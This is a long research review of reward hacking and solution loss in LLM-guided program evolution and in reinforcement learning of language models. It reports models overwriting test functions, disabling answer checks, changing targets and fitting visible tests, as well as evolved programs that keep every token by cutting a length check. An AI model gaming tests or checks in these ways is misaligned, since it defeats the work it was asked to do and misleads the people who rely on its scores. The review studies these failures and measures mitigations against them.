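### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search does not try to keep good candidates. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, keeps the best candidate of each kind. The user chooses a few features and divides their possible values into cells. In its basic form, the algorithm then repeats three steps:

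1. Pick a stored candidate at random and change it.
2. Score the new candidate and measure its features to find its cell.
3. Store it if the cell is empty. If the cell is occupied, keep whichever candidate scores higher.

A high-scoring candidate cannot replace a candidate in another cell because the algorithm never compares their scores. Its high score also doesn't make it more likely to be chosen as a parent. If 100 cells are occupied, an exploit in one of them supplies 1% of the parents, however high its score.

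Suppose a search is looking for a sorting program, and the score is the percentage of tests passed. The features are code length and speed, with two values each. Four programs arrive in this order:

- **Intended solution A** has 30 lines, runs fast and scores 90.
- **Intended solution B** has 10 lines, runs slowly and scores 80.
- **Exploit X** has 5 lines, runs fast and scores 100 by looking up the stored answers.
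- **Exploit Y** is a copy of A with one extra line that looks up the answers. It also runs fast and scores 100.

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 lines | Exploit X (100) | Intended solution B (80) |
| Over 20 lines | Exploit Y (100), which evicted intended solution A (90) | Empty |

Exploit X fills an empty cell, so it replaces neither intended solution. Exploit Y falls in the same cell as A and replaces it. An exploit that is a small edit of a working program is therefore particularly dangerous, because the edit barely changes features such as code length, and the exploit is likely to fall in the working program's cell.

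Intended solution B survives only until a short, slow exploit appears. Adding a pointless delay to exploit X would produce one, and padding X with unused code would produce a long exploit. When a program's features are this easy to change without affecting how it earns its score, exploits can eventually fill every cell. An intended solution survives permanently only if no exploit with the same features can outscore it.

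*RankEvolve* (Nian, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evolves search-engine ranking programs. A new program must score strictly higher than the one in a cell to replace it, so a later exploit could not replace an intended solution by matching its perfect score. The basic evolutionary algorithm lacks this protection, because a new string only has to match the worst one.

Candidates in different cells can still work in the same way. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argue in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that the best candidates in different cells tend to have much in common, and they use this to reduce the number of evaluations MAP-Elites needs. If the candidates have an exploit in common, the same property would help it spread from cell to cell.

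### Populations of programs written by language models

In recent program searches, a language model makes the mutations: it receives existing programs with their scores and proposes an edit or a complete rewrite. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, stores programs in a MAP-Elites grid and divides them among islands. OpenEvolve is an open-source system based on AlphaEvolve.

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to reduce the memory that language models need for long prompts. A model stores intermediate results for every token, or piece of text, it reads. The evolved program decides which tokens' results to keep, and its score is the model's accuracy on RULER, a set of long-prompt tests.

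The team ran four searches of 500 iterations each, three with 9 islands and one with 12, and varied how random the language model's edits were. Two of the searches, one with 9 islands and one with 12, produced programs that scored 95.6 when told to discard 88% of the tokens. The team was suspicious because this nearly matched the model's score of 95.7 with nothing discarded, and both programs were in fact keeping every token.

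The exploit removed a few characters from the code. The original code sorted the tokens so that the best k came last, then returned only those k. The edited code returned the whole list, and the evaluator did not check its length. After the team restored the missing characters, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. The project's best program scores 84.6 under the same conditions.

All four searches began with programs that combined weaker signals of a token's importance, and none found the three signals behind the best program, even with more islands and more random edits. The team made more progress by changing the starting program. One built from signals in the published literature scored about 91.2 at 83% compression before any evolution, and evolution added only about 0.2.

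A longer run, with 12 islands and a budget of 1,500 iterations, did find the three good signals. At iteration 1,073, its best program used all three and scored 90.7 at 83% compression. By iteration 1,264, a program from another line of descent, which removed the same characters, had become the new best with a score of 95.6. The search did not retain the earlier program, so an exploit displaced an intended solution despite the islands. Only one of the three planned runs finished, so this result cannot be used to estimate how often such displacement happens.

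The removed characters were in a part of the program that comments marked as off limits. OpenEvolve did not enforce those comments, and its standard prompt did not mention them to the language model. Poudel and colleagues now check the number of returned tokens at every stage and treat a violation as invalid output, which gets no score. A low score would be less safe, because an archive might still store a low-scoring program in an empty cell.

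### When islands converge

*MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) searched for better cosmology algorithms. To preserve programs, it kept one per cell in a MAP-Elites grid, evolved five islands separately, and stored the highest scorers in an elite archive. Even so, in several early runs all the islands ended up with nearly identical programs.

Migration is one likely reason the islands converged. By default, each island sends copies of its best 10% of programs to the next island in a ring every five generations. A program that outscores all others could therefore reach all five islands in four migrations, or about 20 generations. The four main runs lasted between 233 and 1,165 generations. Li and colleagues reduced the problem by adjusting the frequency and size of migrations, along with several settings for how the language models proposed changes. They found that trial runs of 30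 to 50 generations were enough to reveal convergence.

MadEvolve's grid sorts programs by score, code length and how much they differ from other programs. An exploit that scores much higher than the program it came from can therefore land in a different cell, so that both stay in the grid. But the elite archive would still favour the exploit, as would anyone who chose the final program by score.

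Neither the grid nor the islands prevented a search from exploiting a badly chosen average. One task was to reconstruct the early universe's distribution of matter from a later one. Li and colleagues first scored programs by their average accuracy over all scales, from large structures to small ones. The search found high-scoring programs that gave up much accuracy at large scales for slight gains at small ones. These programs were scientifically useless because the signal of interest is mostly at large scales. Adding a penalty for poor large-scale accuracy solved the problem.

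Optimizing a weighted score can also sacrifice one goal for another without any exploit. In RankEvolve, 80% of the score depends on how many relevant documents appear in the top 100 results and 20% on how well the top 10 are ordered, so a one-point gain on the first measure outweighs a loss of almost four points on the second. Nian and colleagues saw the ordering get worse at the steps where the first measure rose most. On eight unseen datasets, the best program evolved from a standard method raised the first measure from 70.95 to 72.43, while the second fell from 48.16 to 47.90. Both measures improved on the other two groups of unseen datasets. The designers chose the weights deliberately and so accepted this compromise, whereas the cosmologists had not meant to sacrifice large-scale accuracy.

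### Exploits in AlphaEvolve and other code-improving agents

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for better detectors of requests to help with cyberattacks. They also used it to search for better instructions for generating disguised attack requests, which they used to test the detectors.

In early runs, the second search sometimes produced requests so long that they crashed the servers running the model, and the evaluator counted the missing responses as successful attacks. The team mitigated the problem by counting missing responses as failures. The search then raised the success rate of genuine attacks from 20% to 26%.

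In the search for detectors, some designs scored well by luck, because a detector's score depends partly on the random numbers used to start its training. Kramár and colleagues believe that this explains a large early improvement in the score. The evolved detectors also improved less on separate test data than they did in score. Training each design several times reduced the effect. The search, which tried about 2,500 designs, still closed roughly half of the gap between the starting detector's test error and the best possible result.

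One recommendation is to start with a short run, compare the score with measures that the search does not optimize, and fix any discrepancy before running a longer search. This would also help with the exploits in MadEvolve, where large-scale accuracy fell as average accuracy rose.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures such discrepancies on a larger scale. Agents built on three leading language models made thousands of attempts to improve code over many steps. The agents saw results on a public set of evaluations, while the researchers also tested the code on a hidden set. On KernelBench, which involves speeding up programs for graphics processors, 73.8% of optimizations improved the public score without improving the hidden one. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems, 46.8% did.

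Besides exploits in the strict sense, these percentages would include code tuned too closely to the public evaluations, even if it did the intended task legitimately. An optimization can also leave the hidden score unchanged, so the figures do not show how often a working solution disappeared.

The share of cases counted as reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 optimization steps to 57.8% after 100. If every case had the same constant risk per step and never recovered, the 10-step figure would imply about 95% after 100 steps. The slower rise suggests that some tasks are harder to exploit than others, or that some attempts later recover and make real progress.

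Asking the agents to review their own work, either at random or after a sudden jump in the public score, reduced the problem by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some KernelBench settings. It had no consistent benefit on ALE-Bench and made the problem worse in some cases.

### Whether populations are worth their cost

Preserving many kinds of program uses evaluations that could go towards improving the best one. RankEvolve has three islands with 144 grid cells each, or 432 cells in total, but its longest search tried only 300 new programs. At least 30% of the cells therefore stayed empty, and many of the occupied cells can have had only a few programs competing for them. Vassiliades and Mouret also note that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations.

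Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested whether this trade-off is worthwhile. They compared 30 search designs on all 12 pairings of three mathematical problems with four language models, using more than 3.1 million model responses. Their baseline always modified the best program found so far. For a given pairing, every design had the same number of responses and ran five times, while the baseline ran 30 or 100 times to show how much results vary by chance.

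For each design, they estimated the probability that its best results would beat the baseline's on at least 7 of the 12 combinations. The complete OpenEvolve-style design, with MAP-Elites and several islands, had the lowest probability, 3.3%. The highest, 91.4%, was for a simple design that modified the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier one otherwise. Even that advantage was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of designs tested.

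Variety among search methods was more useful. Gupta and colleagues started 12 runs with different designs, stopped the weaker ones at three checkpoints and finished only one. The average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five baseline runs with the same total budget. Running five different designs to completion reached 84.54%, so most of the gain came from stopping weak runs early.

The comparison covers problems where a higher score means a better solution. It shows that grids and islands often do not improve performance enough to justify using them, but it does not test whether they help intended solutions survive alongside an exploit.

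*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports that a search with no population set ten records for fitting circles of different sizes into a square. The search kept only its best program and asked a language model for a replacement at each iteration. It took 15 iterations and cost $27.72.

This is weaker evidence for single-program search than it seems. The starting program had beaten all ten records before the language model changed anything. The search then raised the total score over 12 targets by about 1%, from 59.39 to 59.98, with nearly all of the gain in the first five iterations. It also kept a small archive of the best result for each target, even when that result came from a program that was no longer the overall best.

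A search that keeps only one program would lose an intended solution as soon as an exploit scored higher. Sander guarded against this with a checker that shared no code with the evolved programs. It recalculated each total and rejected any packing in which circles overlapped or crossed the edge of the square, even slightly.

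## Reinforcement learning experiments with deliberate loopholes

Most reinforcement learning experiments with planted loopholes train small open language models for a few hundred steps.

### Overwriting the tests

The experiment in which Qwen3-4B learned to replace run_tests() used 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Each prompt named the function that would check the solution but did not indicate that the model could write its own version of that function. Passing the test earned 3 points, and formatting the code correctly earned 0.5. Training ran for 200 steps, each using 16 problems with 16 rollouts per problem.

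In every run without a countermeasure, exploits started at 0.09% of answers and outnumbered correct ones after about 80 to 100 steps. In the final evaluation on new problems, 79% of answers passed only because they replaced the test, and another 14% replaced it but were also correct. The researchers changed the function's name for this evaluation, so the model had not simply memorized the name. A model trained on the same problems without the loophole almost never used the exploit.

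The untrained model solved about 12% of the test problems, and at least 14% of the trained model's answers were correct, so these figures do not show a large loss of correct answers. The exploit seems mostly to have replaced wrong answers, and its main harm was probably to prevent the improvement that training would otherwise have brought. Near the end of some runs, however, correct answers that also replaced the test became rarer and pure exploits became more common. This is unsurprising because an answer that replaces the test passes whether or not its code works, so training no longer favours working code.

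The exploit's spread also depended on the prompt. In a single run where the prompt explained that run_tests() raises an error when a test fails, the exploit rate reached only about 21%.

### Honest solving returns, then loses

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, the same kind of access to their tests. They chose models from before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became a routine part of training, so that any exploits would come from the experiment itself. In five runs of each model, they saw the same three phases:

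1. **Steps 0 to 10.** Many answers replaced the tests, but most of them failed. The replacements still contained real checks, which the model's own code could not pass.
2. **Steps 10 to 25.** The models largely stopped replacing the tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. **From about step 25.** The models went back to replacing the tests, this time with versions that could not fail. Exploits dominated the rest of training.

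Wu and Tang suggest that the second phase taught the models more about what passes, which made their later exploits more effective. The replicator equation offers a simpler explanation. Replacements with real checks were common at first but received little reward, so training removed them. Replacements that always passed could have been rare at first and spread steadily, becoming noticeable only around step 25. Counting each kind from the first step onward would help decide between these explanations.

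Wu and Tang also tested whether exploits return because correct answers earn too little reward. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them legitimately and never entered the third phase. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of the easier problems, still returned to exploits. In another test, they capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, with caps ranging from 50 down to 10 out of 256. Lower caps made exploits return sooner in both models. This is expected, because the caps weaken training on correct answers, but it confirms that exploits and legitimate solutions compete.

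The table compares models trained with and without the loophole. The models could not use the exploit in the accuracy tests because they had no access to the test function. HumanEval is a separate set of Python problems.

| Measure | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits after training with the loophole | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| LeetCode accuracy, trained with the loophole | 1.2% | 1.9% |
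| LeetCode accuracy, trained without it | 15.2% | 6.8% |
| HumanEval accuracy, trained with the loophole | 57.3% | 43.2% |
| HumanEval accuracy, trained without it | 68.2% | 48.7% |

When trained with the loophole, Phi-4-mini reached less than a tenth of the LeetCode accuracy it reached when trained without it. On HumanEval it still reached about five-sixths, so it kept most of its general programming ability. These gaps include both solutions that the model lost and solutions that it never learned.

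A KL penalty did not prevent the takeover, but its strength of 0.001 was very low.

### Two hundred bad examples

Reinforcement learning usually follows fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a few exploits among those examples could lead exploits to take over during reinforcement learning. In its arithmetic game, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives and returns two files, one with the problem and one with the code that checks the answer. It can therefore solve the problem, change it to an easier one, or disable the check. The researchers also compared every answer with the original problem, but did not use that comparison in training.

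With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to exploit the task. The researchers then fine-tuned models on 15,599 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, which had sometimes cheated unprompted when it could not find a solution. They kept every answer that passed the check, as developers commonly do, so about 1.2% of the examples (roughly 190) were exploits.

Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not adopted the exploit before, now did. They almost never used it at the start of reinforcement learning but used it more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation. Their real accuracy fell as the exploit spread. When Khalifa and colleagues repeated the process for Qwen2.5-7B without the 190 bad examples, exploits stayed near zero and accuracy reached about 78%. This is strong evidence that those examples caused the exploit to spread.

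The bad examples did not have this effect on every model. Llama-3.1-8B rarely used exploits, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. Higher proportions made exploits appear sooner. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% with all three sets, even though the 5% set contained only 100 bad examples. The proportion of bad examples seems to matter more than their number, although the smaller sets also gave the model less training in solving the problems without exploits.

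Training a model on mostly honest examples before reinforcement learning may also reduce its use of exploits. Qwen2.5-3B used exploits about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, but only about 19% of the time when it was first trained on 2,000 examples, 5% of which contained exploits. The other 95% probably made it good enough at the game for honest answers to compete with exploits.

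As exploits took over in each model, they also became less varied. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the check, as in the examples it had seen. Qwen2.5-3B, trained without examples, always changed the target to a number it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B's reliance on a single kind of exploit is better evidence of mode collapse than the gap Khalifa and colleagues cite, between an exploit rate of 96% when the model always chose its most likely output and 85% when it sampled at random. A fully collapsed model would behave the same way in both cases.

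Reinforcing one exploit can make different exploits more common on other tasks. On HumanEval, for example, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing answers that relied on cheating rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. The model typically cheated by writing code that worked only for the visible test cases.

### Losing correct answers without an exploit

Training can also remove correct behaviour because the training tasks never require it. Barzdukas and colleagues showed this by first training Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to mix two behaviours. They took 375 multiple-choice questions, presented each one under two labels, A and B, and fine-tuned the model on two kinds of scripted answer. Answers that began "I am Alice" were correct under label A and were refusals to choose under label B. Answers that began "I am Bob" were the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model used each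 name about half the time.

The model was then trained with reinforcement learning on 480 questions, all with label A, and rewarded only for correct answers. It came to answer as Alice almost every time. Averaged over five runs, its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on identical questions under label B. Training on label B had the opposite effect.

The reward did not discourage correct answers under label B. But the Bob answers earned no reward under label A, so training removed them, and they were the model's only correct answers under label B. Training also taught the model little about the questions, since the original Gemma model already answered 65% of them correctly.

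Accuracy under label A less than doubled when the share of Alice answers doubled, because the researchers measured accuracy using only the model's most likely output, which exaggerates small differences between the two names. When they sampled at random in a preliminary test, accuracy doubled, from 0.30 to 0.60.

The result held for three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and for a mixture of 20 behaviours. That mixture had six labels, and each behaviour answered questions under three of them. Training on three labels selected the one behaviour that answered under all three, and accuracy under the other three fell to zero.

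Another version, with years as labels, shows how a rare behaviour can survive until it becomes useful. Barzdukas and colleagues taught a model to answer questions labelled up to a cutoff year and refuse later ones. The cutoff was 2024 in 80% of the examples, 2025 in 15% and 2026 in 5%. Training on 2025 questions raised the share of the 2025-cutoff behaviour to 81%. The 2026-cutoff behaviour earned the same reward at that stage, and enough of it remained for training on 2026 questions to raise its share to 96%. None of the behaviours included answering 2027 questions, so training had nothing to select and accuracy on them stayed at zero throughout.

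In these artificial mixtures, the researchers deliberately tied success under one label to refusal under another, so the experiments show that such losses can happen but not how often they do.

### When exploits fail to spread

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, across many training runs, models learned to use planted exploits very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to. The non-profit research group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on them. It tried giving the models one attempt or several, changing the mix of exploits, and adjusting the training settings.

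EleutherAI measured exploits by comparing each answer's result on a flawed check with its result on a secure one. In one example run, the gap between the two grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. This growth overstates the spread of exploits, because much of the gap came from genuine attempts that contained errors but passed the flawed check.

EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models do not readily transfer a tendency to exploit from one problem to another. It tested this by fine-tuning models on 13 of 26 kinds of exploit and then giving them problems with the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B both found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B used exploits about 25% of the time and Qwen3-32B less than 5%.

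The choice of model cannot fully explain the difference, because Wu and Tang also trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with their LeetCode loophole, and exploits reached 79% and 75%. A likely reason is that a single exploit worked on every LeetCode problem, so each success made the same exploit more likely on all the others. With 26 kinds of exploit in equal numbers, each would work on only about 4% of problems, and a model that does not transfer the habit from one kind to another would have to discover each separately. An experiment could test this directly by varying the number of exploits while keeping everything else the same.

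Another possible reason is how readily the models tried exploits at the start. Exploits were already common in the runs by Moya and colleagues, and they took over quickly. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), four models learned about exploits before or during training, either from the prompt or from synthetic documents about the test system. Exploits spread in all four models with both sources. Instructions not to use exploits delayed and reduced their spread but did not prevent it.

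One of the four was Llama-3.1-8B, which had hardly ever cheated in the arithmetic game, so a model's resistance in one experiment is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Information about an exploit is also not always enough for a model to learn to use it. EleutherAI's problems contained hints from which each exploit could be worked out, but a hint affects training only after the model acts on it and earns a reward.

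### Looking for exploits before they are common

In a later study, EleutherAI tried to detect exploits while they were still too rare to appear in ordinary samples. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on exploits and tested the model at several points during training. In each test, EleutherAI started the model's reasoning with a few words that led towards an exploit and measured how often the model went on to use one. It then adjusted for how likely the model was to write those words itself, a method called importance sampling. For example, if an opening leads to an exploit 10% of the time, but the model would write that opening only once in a million attempts, the opening adds one in ten million to the estimated exploit rate.

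At the earliest points, the estimates were between a hundred and a hundred thousand times too low. The first estimate was about 3 in a billion, but the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. The method relied on the model thinking about an exploit before using it, which at first it usually didn't do. Of 56 early exploits, 62.5% had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning, compared with 17% of 192 later ones. The early exploits looked accidental, and reinforcement learning could reward such accidents before the model shows any sign of intending to cheat.

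The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. From the first few measurements, EleutherAI perfectly separated the 6 cases in which an exploit later exceeded 10% from the 10 in which it did not. But this was an easy test, since most of the negative cases came from models trained on unrelated material. The study used only fine-tuning, so the method still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

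### What sets the time of takeover

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measures how an exploit's initial rarity affects its spread. The company asked Llama-3.2-1B to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a different word in each experiment.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
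| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 |

"Midnight" was a fifth as common as "forgotten" and took 7 steps longer, while "copper" was a fifth as common as "midnight" and took 27 steps longer. The replicator equation would predict nearly equal delays. Sampling probably explains the difference, because each step used a batch of 128 responses, and at first about two-thirds of batches that size would contain no "copper". The lowest percentages are uncertain because they match only 1, 2 and 3 occurrences in 640 stories.

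Prime Intellect concludes that rare exploits spread slowly but are never safe to ignore. The evidence does not show that this holds for extremely rare exploits. A 100-step run produces 12,800 responses, so an exploit with an initial probability of one in a million would have only about a 1% chance of appearing even once, unless training made it more likely.

The difficulty of the visible task also mattered. In another set of runs, the company rewarded the word "silver" in short texts that also had to follow a list of rules. "Silver" appeared in half of the responses after 38 steps when the rules were almost impossible to satisfy together, after 47 or 51 steps when the model satisfied them from the start, and after 58 or 77 steps when the model could still gradually improve at following them. This agrees with Wu and Tang's finding that exploits return sooner when legitimate work earns less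 reward.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied takeover times in 325 runs with Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. The runs covered 33 training recipes, which differed in model, problem order, learning rate, number of rollouts and other settings. Most used the LeetCode loophole. In the rest, a model could pass by writing code that worked only for the examples in the prompt.

They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are exploits. They count a correct answer as an exploit if it also replaces the test with a useless or weaker one, so correct solutions are not necessarily rare at onset.

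A higher initial exploit rate did not always lead to an earlier onset. This is compatible with the results for single words, because Prime Intellect kept the model, task and settings the same in that comparison. When those also change, they can outweigh the initial rate. Deng and colleagues found that several of them affected onset:

- **More rollouts per problem** could bring onset forward, because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit. But a step with 64 rollouts per problem uses four times as many samples as one with 16, so an earlier step does not necessarily mean that the exploit needed less training data.
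- **Putting easy problems first** led to an earlier onset than many other orders. A possible reason is that it leaves the hard problems together at the end, where few correct answers compete with the exploit.
- **Changing the learning rate** could also shift onset considerably. In one recipe with less than half the usual rate, it appears that no run reached 50%.

Onset varied even between runs with the same recipe. Deng and colleagues repeatedly divided ten runs of each recipe into two groups of five and compared their median onsets. The two medians differed by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for one recipe. A single run is therefore weak evidence that one recipe is safer than another.

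Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict onset without running the full training. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and anything else. At every simulated step, it draws rollouts, scores them as GRPO would, and updates the probabilities for all problems. It learns from real runs how strongly success on one problem affects the others.

After learning from ten runs of the 0.6B model, the simulator predicted the median onset for eight recipes with the 4B model. Its average error was 11.3%, about half the error of estimates from five real runs of the same recipe. For one recipe, the error was exactly zero with both methods, probably because none of its runs reached 50% and the researchers recorded the final step instead. Without that recipe, the average error would be about 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the five real runs.

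Training on one problem affects the answers to others, which helps to explain which exploits spread. With the second loophole, most answers that passed only the visible examples were at first ordinary faulty code. Code deliberately fitted to the examples was much rarer but eventually dominated. Fitting the examples works wherever the prompt shows them, but a mistake in one program is seldom useful in another, which could also be why the share of wrong programs did not grow in Zhang's runs.

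Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four new orders for the problems and tested them in real training. On average, onset came 96.6% later than with four comparison orders. The comparison orders included one that put easy problems first and one that put problems with high exploit rates first, so the advantage over a random order may be smaller.

The delay only modestly improved accuracy before onset. Counting only correct answers without an exploit, accuracy was 4.7% higher in relative terms (for example, 20.9% instead of 20%) after nearly twice as many steps. The exploit can still take over afterwards, so the benefit depends on someone noticing its spread and stopping the run.

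### Small models and chosen loopholes

Researchers chose the settings in these experiments partly because they produce exploits. The LeetCode researchers looked for problems hard enough to produce exploits within a reasonable number of steps, and removed those that the model already solved every time. After its unsuccessful runs, EleutherAI decided to focus on GPT-OSS because it wanted to produce exploits reliably. The frequency of takeover in published experiments is therefore weak evidence of its frequency in ordinary training.

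Most of the models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and it is unclear how the results would change with size. A larger model can solve more problems legitimately, which should slow an exploit's spread, but it can also find exploits that a smaller one would miss.

Planted loopholes are also usually simple and available on every problem. Exploitation of a loophole that appears in only a few tasks might spread more slowly, as in EleutherAI's runs, and might need far more than the 100 to 400 steps typical of these experiments. A short run in which no exploit becomes dominant is therefore weak evidence of safety. If Wu and Tang had stopped their runs at step 20, for example, they would have seen models abandoning exploits in favour of legitimate solutions.

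## Experiments on variety among correct answers

Intended solutions can also disappear when there is no loophole. Barzdukas and colleagues showed this with mixtures of behaviours built for the purpose. Experiments on ordinary mathematics and programming problems suggest that it also happens in standard training, although researchers disagree about how much models really lose.

### Base models that overtake trained ones

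In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open language models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, giving each model up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They also tested two coding models and one that answers questions about images.

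The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) overtook them when given more attempts, typically tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics questions, the 32B base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

To see when the loss occurs, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones:

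| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps brought most of the improvement on new problems and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. Over the last 150 steps, pass@1 rose by 1.2 points and pass@256 fell by 2.7. By the end, the model could solve about 43 fewer of the new problems within 256 attempts. The early loss is small enough to depend on the algorithm. With three of the five other algorithms the team tried, pass@256 on the new problems was slightly higher than the base model's.

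Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a 7B base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, only the base model solved four, and only the trained model solved one. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row.

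They conclude more broadly that all of the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. As part of their evidence, they found that a base model assigned high probability to its trained version's answers, but they checked only two problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers some support from a 1.5B model. Reinforcement learning corrected the model's most likely answer to 29 school-level problems, all of which the base model could already solve within 64 attempts.

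### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a test has two problems, and training raises the success rate on the easy one from 20% to 80% but lowers it on the hard one from 1% to 0.01%.

| Attempts | Base: easy | Base: hard | Base: average | Trained: easy | Trained: hard | Trained: average |
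|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 80% | 0.01% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 89% | 10% | 49.4% | 100% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 81.7% | 100% | 1% | 50.5% |
| 256 | 100% | 92% | 96.2% | 100% | 3% | 51.3% |

The base model takes the lead at 11 attempts. Losing the hard problem barely lowers pass@1 because the base model seldom solved it on the first try.

A large fall in the success rate on the hard problem probably comes from training on other problems. If all of the hard problem's rollouts fail, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the model. If one succeeds, GRPO makes that solution more likely. On average, then, the problem's own rollouts should raise its success rate.

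### Lost variety spreads between questions

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) tested this in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* by counting successes during training. Each pass through the training set included 16 rollouts per question, so ten passes give 160 attempts at each one. They compared the number of questions solved at least once during training with the number the base model solved in the same number of attempts.

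The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of mathematics questions. Training at first solved new questions faster than repeated sampling from the unchanged base model, but then solved them more slowly and ended with fewer solved.

If training on one question did not affect the others, the model would keep answering its unsolved questions as the base model does, and this should not happen. Song and colleagues conclude that as the model concentrates on a few answers to the questions it can solve, its answers to the questions it cannot solve also become less varied.

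The models in training had tried fewer distinct final answers on their unsolved questions than the base model had on its own, which fits this explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of unsolved questions differ. The number of solved questions is better evidence because it avoids this problem.

Shared parameters can therefore spread a loss of variety in answers from one problem to another, just as they can spread an exploit. An accurate reward does not prevent this, because although it never penalizes the rare solution to a hard question, it cannot reinforce that solution until the model produces it.

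### Entropy collapse and its relation to reward

Many researchers track variety using policy entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, averaged over the text it writes. Entropy collapse is a sharp fall in this measure during training.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a simple relation between entropy H and test performance R:

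R = −a e^H + b

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, for example, a model with an entropy of 0.6 scores 0.42. Under this formula, the score rises only as entropy falls. It reaches its maximum of b − a, or 0.5 in this example, when entropy is zero.

Cui and colleagues trained eleven models without a KL penalty or other measures to control entropy. In the first twelfth of training, entropy fell by roughly three-quarters and the models made about three-quarters of their eventual gains. By fitting the constants to the first 36 steps, the researchers could predict performance over the next 200 with an error of about 1%.

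They argue that entropy falls when the model's likely choices are also the rewarded ones. Suppose a model chooses between two next steps with probabilities of 80% and 20%. If the likelier step earns more reward and its probability rises to 90%, entropy falls from 0.72 to 0.47 bits. If the less likely step earns more and its probability rises to 30%, entropy increases to 0.88 bits. The first case is more common because pretrained models usually prefer the better step.

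This relation does not show that models lose correct solutions. A similar curve could appear if a model only stopped giving wrong answers, since that also lowers entropy. A good fit also does not establish that entropy limits performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which deliberately minimizing entropy improved results. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports worse mathematical performance both when entropy collapsed and when it grew very large. In the training runs described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), low entropy sometimes accompanied useful progress, and one run that kept its entropy had erratic accuracy.

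Yue and colleagues tested whether low entropy explains the trained model's lower pass@k at large k. They raised its sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A higher temperature makes all unlikely tokens more likely, whether or not they are useful, so it may not bring back a particular solution that has become rare.

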